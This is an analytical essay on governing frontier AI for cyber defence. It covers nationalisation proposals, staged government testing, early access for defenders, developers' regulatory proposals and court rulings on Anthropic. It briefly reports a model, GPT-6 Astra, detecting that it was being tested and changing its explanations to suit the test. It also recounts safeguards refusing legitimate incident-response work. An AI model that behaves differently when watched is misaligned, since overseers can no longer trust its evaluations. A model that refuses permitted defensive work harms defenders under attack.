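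The political details look much less accurate. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones he examined had come true or were on course. But there had been no merger or alliance of democracies, Congress had not provided trillions, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Three weeks later the government did coerce a developer, but its order barred Britain, one of the allies Aschenbrenner wanted in the project, from Anthropic's models. In September Trump told the companies to police themselves. The forecast has until 2028 to come true, but so far the government has taken control of releases and has not built anything.

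Aschenbrenner also overestimated how far ahead the leading companies would stay. He expected open-weight models to trail them by a couple of years, but AISI measured a gap of only months on cyber tasks. If that holds, a project that kept its model secret would give defenders much less time than he assumed.

One reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts his premises about spending, AGI and military competition but denies that a government takeover follows from them. Events in 2026 support this reply. Officials became alarmed about AI's military uses but still chose testing, export controls and voluntary agreements.

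### The public-interest case

Other supporters of nationalisation care less about China than about who owns the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to seize the AI companies without compensation, calling this "a sovereignty question, and the people must win." The companies' own researchers warn that AI might kill everyone, and their backers expect it to eliminate many office jobs. The public cannot see inside the companies to judge whether these predictions are sincere or meant to attract investors.

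He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, since other laws would still apply to smaller harms, but the complaint that a company is helping to write its own limits is harder to dismiss. His legal route is also doubtful. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but its powers over information and priority orders fall well short of seizure. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

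Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a calmer case in The Business Times in May 2026. They treat AI as a public good that should serve everyone. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their argument before rejecting most of it. According to that summary, advanced AI can disable power grids or help design a pathogen, and states already control nuclear technology because it has both civilian and military uses. A few companies may also turn their economic power into political power. Finally, the public paid for much of the early research and produced the data, so it deserves a share of the returns. In his introduction to *Kopi Time E178*, an episode of his DBS podcast, Baig described public ownership of a substantial part of the companies' equity as a possible alternative to full nationalisation.

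The safety and fairness arguments support different policies. A government could pay citizens a dividend from AI profits and leave all release decisions to the companies, or it could control releases without owning a share. Objections to the fairness argument therefore do not refute the safety argument. For example, Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that influencing a technology does not make people its owners. That objection addresses the public's claim to profits but not the concern about pathogens.

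A third proposal, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), would have the state take over both companies and run them for the public if investors abandoned them. This avoids having to take over profitable companies against their will, but it wouldn't help defenders unless the companies failed.

### Ownership, a single project or gradual control

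All these plans are called nationalisation, though they would change quite different things. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the word as confusing as it is useful.

| | Who trains the models | Who pays | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Public employees in state laboratories | Taxpayers, who also receive any profits | Whoever the government chooses, which could include the public |
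| A single public-private project | Staff of the merged companies, under military-style security | Congress, together with the companies | The armed forces and security agencies first, civilians later |
| Soft nationalisation | Competing companies, as now | Mostly private investors, with public money from subsidies, contracts or share purchases | Ordinary customers, unless officials restrict access |

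Aschenbrenner expects a single project in which the government would deal with the developers much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He notes that this would leave the developers more freedom than nuclear weapons contractors have, because those contractors may build components but never possess an assembled weapon.

Soft nationalisation is a gradual increase in state influence over companies that remain private. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) also counts subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government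 5% of its shares. Washington already holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special power over that company's operations.

Kalash's definition is so broad that it would cover many defence contractors and banks. It also combines owning shares with giving orders, though a government can do one without the other. A 5% stake without votes would give the government a share of OpenAI's profits but no say over its models. The Commerce Department owned no part of Anthropic in June and still decided who could use Fable 5.

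Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. As Reason describes the plan, the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considers harmful to citizens. The companies would still train the models and compete with one another, but the same shareholder would have seats on all their boards.

### How defenders are supposed to gain

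Under full state ownership or a single project, one authority could control the strongest model, the buildings that house it and the order in which people repair the flaws it finds. Aschenbrenner wants that authority to use superintelligence to secure critical infrastructure, the armed forces and government. He does not describe how it would do this, but most of the steps follow from his plan.

The project would train a model and keep it off the market, so outsiders couldn't jailbreak it or collect its answers to train a copy. Publishing patches would also be safer, because attackers would have no such model to help them turn a patch into an exploit. The advantage would last until a Chinese company or an open-weight developer trained a comparable model.

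But withholding a model from everyone else also means withholding it from most defenders, because companies and volunteers maintain the software that governments, hospitals and banks run on. Officials would have to search all of that software for flaws themselves or let outsiders use the model, and each outsider could leak it. The public-interest plans make a model harder to withhold, because they depend on money that companies earn by selling access. Sanders wants his fund to use that money for cash payments, healthcare, education and housing.

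Theft is a serious risk because the thief gets the model without its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. Aschenbrenner would guard the computers that run the model as strictly as those that train it. A small hospital could hardly connect its systems to a facility guarded that strictly, so it would have to rely on government staff to find and report flaws in those systems.

A central authority could direct those staff to work first on the software behind power, water and payments, and have repairs ready before it announced any flaws. But owning the model would not give it control of the machines that need the repairs. As with the FreeBSD patch, each machine's owner would still have to install every fix. A law requiring infrastructure operators to install patches and replace unsupported equipment would address this more directly than buying Anthropic.

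### The Manhattan Project comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb to show how governments come to take a new technology seriously. The physicist Leo Szilard got a warning to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale American effort began that December. Washington's sudden turn in 2026, after years of light regulation, fits this pattern fairly well.

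The comparison is less useful as a guide to running a project. In 1941 nobody was selling atomic bombs, so the government could create the industry and be its only customer. Frontier models already have a huge number of private users, and the June shutdown gave some idea of what losing the best ones would be like.

Khanna adds that a government can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, whereas AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread to universities, open repositories and Chinese developers. He concedes that the nuclear comparison works better for the few most capable models. Aschenbrenner answers that those models require computing clusters so expensive that only two or three leading developers will remain. Officials can guard American clusters, but that would not stop someone from training a comparable model elsewhere.

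The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that a government project can keep secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Still, that was four years after the first American test, and four years would be a very long lead in AI. Congress knew nothing about the original project, but Aschenbrenner wants lawmakers involved this time, with Senate confirmation for the key officials.

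### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the choice without assuming a government takeover is coming. Hadshar and Davidson call their paper a rough note, but they trace the effects of centralisation in more detail than its supporters do.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, so it could more easily delay a model that looked unsafe. But losing competition would also do damage, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell better products sooner. Thierer fears that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, and Khanna expects state-run labs to produce slower and less capable AI. When Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, defenders could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they would have no substitute if a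 single project had to switch off its model.

Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown is worth accepting if the alternative is that China steals everything. This is a good answer if the security works. His answer on talent is weaker. He admits that researchers would have to accept close surveillance and limits on their freedom to leave, and he appeals to their duty to "serve the free world". Some would refuse, and many of the foreign researchers in American labs might never get a clearance.

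State leadership could ease or worsen an arms race. Hadshar and Davidson think that pooling Western computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to proceed cautiously at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by starting its own central project or by blockading Taiwan, where much of the chip supply comes from. A government that had justified its project as a race would also find it politically hard to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that any imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't building it, which gives other states a strong reason to interfere.

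Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort in any case. He proposes that the United States offer other countries a deal modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. If they gave up their own projects, it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack them with it. They would have to trust that promise just when the United States had gained a decisive advantage over them. Forethought explored a project shared between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but it has no current plans to continue most of that work.

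A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. It would also hold everything a spy could want, so attacks might come earlier and be more determined. Training methods would remain the hardest thing to guard because, as RAND notes, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Merging the companies would put more of those secrets within reach of each insider. The government has also failed to protect its own data, and Aschenbrenner's list of successful state espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from Washington. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation would probably stop weaker thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, by helping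 them directly or setting strict standards.

They conclude that the effects of centralisation are very unclear but probably bad on balance, mainly because concentrating so much power raises the risk of a coup. They would reconsider if only a single project could achieve adequate security, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if someone designed reliable checks on the project's power.

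They also suggest compromises. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly weaker than its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The state would keep the strongest model for a time, and defenders would still have a choice of suppliers. Alternatively, several companies could continue as they are but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, which a government could require without buying shares in them.

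## The case for government testing and early access

Companies could keep building frontier models while officials test each one before release and help defenders get it before the public does. Developers would still compete, and the government would add resources that no company has. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes a federal law and lists several of these resources: classified intelligence, secure computers, the ability to coordinate with other governments, and expertise in defending against cyber, biological and nuclear attacks.

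A discovery made public in December 2026 suggests what officials can add. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were independently testing unreleased models when they found flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so repairing one program would not remove them, and everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government, had consulted it on what to disclose and when, and were keeping their methods secret. The government then called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A government is much better placed than a developer to press banks, ministries and suppliers to do the same. The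 US government did not need a better model than the companies had, but it depended on them to report what they found.

### Buying time to adapt

Supporters of early access expect dangerous capabilities to spread before long. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Only a few companies can afford to train the first model with a given capability, but the cost then falls until many others can build an equivalent. Stopping all of them would require increasingly intrusive control over computing. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to become harder to harm.

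The buffer can last at most as long as the diffusion lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it reaches models anyone can use without safeguards. Defenders rarely get all of that time. If the lag is six months, and testing and choosing partners take two, defenders have four months before attackers catch up, and less if attackers jailbreak or steal the frontier model.

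*Defense Factory*, OpenAI's account of using AI agents to search its own software for flaws and prepare fixes, defines the defender's window even more strictly. Its diagram has one curve for frontier models, one for widely available models and one for the defences an organisation has put to work. The window is the gap between those defences and the widely available models. A hospital that has a frontier model but hasn't started using it therefore gains nothing, however far ahead the frontier is. The curves are illustrative and not based on measurements.

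The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, came to a similar view in a rapid review of AI and cybersecurity. They expect attackers to benefit first and think defenders could gain the advantage later, with investment and coordination. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports their view that restricting access to the most advanced models may gain time, but that long-term security depends more on building resilient systems.

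Who should have a capability in the meantime depends on how dangerous it is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* in 2025 and distinguished three approaches:

- Promote access: developers make capabilities that carry little risk widely available and help defenders adopt them.
- Manage access: for riskier capabilities, developers vet users and allow more to those who need them for defence.
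- Deny by default: developers withhold the most dangerous capabilities from almost everyone.

Defenders have priority under all three approaches. Even a developer that denies access by default should let some defenders use the model, so they can prepare for attackers who get a similar one. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a message is a scam benefits from the first approach. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which was close to the third.

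Once an open-weight model can do what a developer has been withholding, attackers no longer need the developer's model, and further restriction mainly holds back defenders. Someone has to keep measuring both open-weight and frontier models to detect when this happens, which is a good reason for government testing even if officials have no power to block anything.

### How staged access works

Under staged access, a developer releases a model in steps, first to its own staff and then to government testers. Executive Order 14409 says the testers may have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners do. They need a version with its cyber safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also need the ordinary version to see whether its safeguards hold. The security checks at this stage apply mainly to the government, which has to keep the model and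 the test findings from spies. In OpenAI's plan, testers would recommend changes, and the company would decide whether to go ahead with the release and would publish its response to the recommendations.

A small group of partners then gets the model for real defensive work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It can also examine a finished program without the source code, which helps defenders study malware. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), these customers may not be able to use the model under "zero data retention", which means OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. This applies especially to customers who use the model through another company's platform,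 where OpenAI can see less of who is using it and why. Some banks may hesitate to search confidential code if OpenAI keeps records, but without them OpenAI could hardly notice a partner misusing the model.

The next, much larger group gets access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI started in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals prove their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Those approved get fewer refusals when they use the models for security education, defensive programming and vulnerability research. To get the most permissive model, they must also show that they work as cyber defenders.

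At the end of April OpenAI opened the programme to government at every level, including local offices. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists cloud companies, hospitals, school districts and water utilities among the other intended users. Many of these cannot run such a model themselves, so OpenAI wants to reach them through contractors that manage security for several clients, which means placing more trust in those contractors. Such contractors rely on remote-management software, and abuse of that software made up 26% of detections in a report by the security company Guardz, cited by TechInformed. An attacker who broke into one contractor might get a permissive model and a way into its clients' systems.

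Allied governments also use OpenAI's cyber models. The company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users.

The public gets access last, with the ordinary safeguards in place. But the stages can happen at the same time. OpenAI staged permissions by offering the permissive version of GPT-5.4 alongside a standard one, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Staging permissions gets a model to unvetted defenders sooner, but it also lets attackers start looking for jailbreaks sooner.

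Developers have described the conditions for opening the next stage of access only in general terms. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the company wants to be able to revoke access if it detects misuse. More definite conditions follow from the purpose of the delay. Before a developer admits thousands of defenders, its identity checks should keep out impostors and its monitoring should catch misuse. Before it admits the public, its safeguards should have withstood serious attempts to break them, and partners should have had time to patch the worst flaws they found. If an open-weight model reaches the same level first, there is little reason to delay further.

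In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the US government's framework a de facto licensing system. Its conditions were still secret, and it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. If they could not, allied agencies might have to wait until the US government had finished its tests.

### OpenAI's October blueprint

The term "defender's window" spread after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the incident had shown what typical attackers would be able to do in the coming months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, makes the claim more generally, describing the present as "a brief period" in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

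OpenAI asks governments to require everyone who trains, hosts, builds products on or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. Governments should also pay attention to older problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The security requirement could help defenders more than a few weeks of early access, since it would apply to organisations that never receive a restricted model.

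OpenAI sells defensive AI, so it gains when customers believe they must act quickly. But the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave much the same warning in June. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, its agencies wrote that models capable of serious cyberattacks were months away from being widely available. They recommended mostly familiar remedies, such as patching faster and controlling who can log in. The two warnings are reasons to act quickly, but they don't show that defenders are ahead.

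### Testing by law

OpenAI's June proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, would do the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could not approve or block a release. It would have to finish by a deadline set in law, and if it missed the deadline for lack of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

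Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but thinks companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that he wants Congress to apply to companies at or near the frontier:

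1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can stop its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
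3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees, so they can check how safety measures work in practice.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

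The power over internal use departs most from existing American practice. It would let officials act in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before release, but only if the developer's assessment or an evaluator inside the company had alerted them.

The waiting period concerns a different danger, that AI systems will improve their successors too quickly for people to keep control. It could also delay defenders if companies had to stop using the model altogether. Anthropic is avoiding this in its own 14-day trial of the idea by letting staff use a model for security and safety research during the wait, once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

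Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' goals, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Enforcing such a limit would require someone with the power to stop a company, and OpenAI's June proposal denied CAISI that power. But their argument concerns superintelligence and has little bearing on whether a hospital should get a cyber model in March or May.

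OpenAI and Amodei also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override those that cover the same frontier risks. Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported. The Business Times argued that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

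### Whether the rules serve the companies that propose them

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, its chief executive asked Congress for rules that would also bind its competitors. Critics of the large developers are wary of such requests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, called the timing suspicious because the companies want to slow frontier AI development just as cheap Chinese open-weight models are undercutting them. Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are at least partly genuine.

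Testing and audits take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's. Staged access would be harder still on open-weight developers, who cannot check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, watch for misuse or take the model back. A law that made such controls a condition of release could end open-weight releases at the frontier without mentioning them. Amodei also wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres and take stricter measures against distillation. These steps might lengthen the defender's window, but they would also weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

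In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules to its own advantage. He can point out that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. He says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, an option competitors would not have under a legal duty.

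A company's proposal can be sound even if its motive is self-interested, and lawmakers can limit the advantage it gains. Both companies would apply the strictest duties only to the most capable models, which would spare most start-ups. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests a bargain. The leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would preserve some competition, but it would also shorten the diffusion lag if the released models were good at attacking.

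Companies that help write the rules may also make them too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law based on those standards would give a false sense of security.

### Whether examiners can be independent

Shortly before Amodei's second essay, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to look at internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. An invited examiner can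 evidently publish a result that strengthens the case for regulation, but Anthropic did not have to invite METR and does not have to do so again.

A legal right of access would remove that weakness, and both Amodei's embedded evaluators and OpenAI's mandatory tests would provide one. But OpenAI would have each large developer hire an outside auditor every year, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing. To address this, OpenAI proposes common standards for audits and government certification for the organisations that assess models. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

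Government examiners also depend on companies for staff. OpenAI wants CAISI to hire quickly, pay competitively and bring in experienced AI researchers for temporary tours of duty. Many of these researchers would come from the companies they examine and might expect to go back. The deadline in OpenAI's plan also means that Congress could defeat mandatory testing without repealing it, by giving CAISI too little money to finish in time. A developer might gain by answering questions slowly, unless the deadline were extended to cover the time examiners spent waiting.

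Tom's Hardware reported that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the test. An examiner independent of OpenAI would have faced the same problem. Employee-level access helps because an evaluator inside the company can compare a model's test results with its behaviour in everyday work.

### Whether private defenders wait too long

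Private companies run most infrastructure in the United States and write much of the software that the rest depends on. These companies can't use a model while the government is testing it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the lag is the same for cyber capabilities, a full 30 days of government testing would use up about a quarter of it before the first trusted partner started work.

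Developers' safeguards provide the clearest examples of private defenders going without a model. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the team first tried commercial frontier models. An investigator has to give the model the attacker's own commands and exploits, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish this from an attack. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own computers, and within hours finished work that usually takes days. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to the military, and he declares a commercial interest in looser access rules.

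OpenCode, which makes a programming tool, had a similar experience in October. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two Yale law students, recounts that attackers struck the company for 48 hours straight. Frontier models helped at first, then refused. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's trusted access programme, and by luck OpenAI accepted it during the attack.

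Neither company was waiting for government testers. Their experience suggests that any queue harms an organisation already under attack, so an early-access scheme should admit private defenders before they need help. Officials could also shorten the wait by testing a model while the first partners use it, though those partners would then be working with a model that nobody outside the developer has fully examined. OpenAI's proposal would already let outside evaluators examine a model before CAISI does or at the same time.

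A small water utility that passes every check may still be unable to afford a frontier model. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States and giving priority to essential services such as water and electricity. But the developer decides who receives such a subsidy and how long it lasts. Defenders outside these programmes may now wait longer for access, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

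The Yale students propose an emergency line that would give victims of cyberattacks monitored access to unrestricted models for about 72 hours. CISA could confirm many callers' identities quickly, because it already knows the nearly 7,800 infrastructure operators that use its free scanning service and has warned organisations of intrusions more than 4,300 times since late 2022, often before they had noticed anything. The students add that lying to a federal agency is a crime, but that will hardly deter a gang abroad. Ondrejka points out that intruders steal credentials, so a criminal inside a hospital's network might call the emergency line posing as the hospital.

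## The case for wide access and limited government power

Emergency lines, subsidies and trusted-access programmes are meant to reach defenders whom restrictions have left out. Some writers would instead drop most of the restrictions. They argue that defenders as a whole gain more when anyone can use a capable model than when officials choose the users, and many also distrust the power this choice gives a government.

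### Why officials might choose badly

Most defenders work for private companies, many of them small or foreign, and each looks after a different mix of software. Officials approved only 111 recipients of Mythos. CISA's scanning service has nearly 7,800 users, but few of them are start-ups, volunteer projects or foreign hospitals.

Officials can hardly know which of these defenders needs a model most. Hugging Face and OpenCode did not know it themselves until somebody attacked them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues more generally that markets discover what works by letting many firms try, and that state officials who pick winners in advance cut that process short. A larger group of users would also examine software that a short list of partners would never look at, such as a 15-year-old billing system that only one water utility uses.

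The best reply is that most organisations share much of their software. A few hundred companies and projects maintain the operating systems, browsers and code libraries that nearly everyone depends on, so giving access to a short list can protect many people who are not on it. Access is also worth little to those who don't use it. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* relays a warning from institute fellow Dario Marino that the firms most at risk of cyberattack also underinvest in defence. Wide access therefore helps most where an organisation has its own software and someone who can examine it.

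Supporters of wide access add that determined attackers will get capable models anyway. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had used answers from Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, a model it was about to release with open weights. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, says that if this is true, the model that Washington had switched off in June "lives on inside its Chinese rival". The allegation is unproven, and a hostile state is more capable than most attackers. A restriction that fails to stop Beijing may still delay a small extortion gang, which is a greater threat to hospitals.

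### Altman's objection

The preview of GPT-5.6 was a practical test of the argument about selection. The government approved access "on a customer by customer basis", according to an Altman memo described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026)).

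His objection is narrower than Thierer's, since OpenAI itself chooses customers through its trusted access programme. The two sides disagree about who should choose. A developer knows its customers and can admit thousands of them quickly, though it may favour those who pay most. An intelligence agency is more likely to know that a customer's parent company works for a foreign government.

The approvals delayed access for most defenders by less than two weeks in this case, from the start of the preview on 26 June to the public release on 9 July. By then Altman was describing a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). In September he called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). He may have changed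 his mind, but a chief executive who needs officials' goodwill for his next launch has good reason to praise them in public, so his remarks are weak evidence of how well the process worked.

### Power without published rules

Thierer thinks that government control would corrupt both AI companies and their regulators. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set U.S. airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer expects AI companies under state control to compete for officials' favour in the same way. He also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and he fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would control what its models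 say. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

The airline example supports him more on prices and competition than on safety. Congress abolished the board but left another agency in charge of certifying aircraft, and testing whether a model can break into a power station is closer to certifying aircraft than to what the board did.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in October 2026 that the executive branch can take a model off the market without meeting a published threshold, giving public reasons or offering an appeal. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato sees this as possible jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they have no clear legal power to demand. A president could use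 the same tools against a company whose model he considered "too woke", and the FTC already intends to act against ideological bias in AI when it thinks the bias deceives consumers.

Cato goes too far in saying that no statute binds the executive. According to the essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the June letter to Anthropic cited a provision of export law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology. But a vague provision and a secret justification leave a company with little to challenge. A law with published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal would remedy this. It could still let officials restrict a model, so anyone who wants wide access for its own sake needs a further argument.

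### What the courts have accepted

Judges have examined the government's treatment of Anthropic in a dispute that began before the export controls. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Three days later Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

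Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two different statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They had also denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. Officials had continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic, which they called a threat.

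A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken serious action against it, but not that the speech caused the action, which a retaliation claim also requires (opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026)). The judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and acted against it only when it refused a contract term. They also excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, pointing out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the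 designation, and did not decide the free-speech question. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Both courts agreed that a developer may criticise the government. They did not settle whether a developer's decisions about how people use a model are themselves speech. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that Judge Lin left this question open. Under the Washington ruling, officials can penalise a company for refusing a term if they can show that they acted because of the refusal rather than the criticism. Neither case concerned a restriction on releasing a model.

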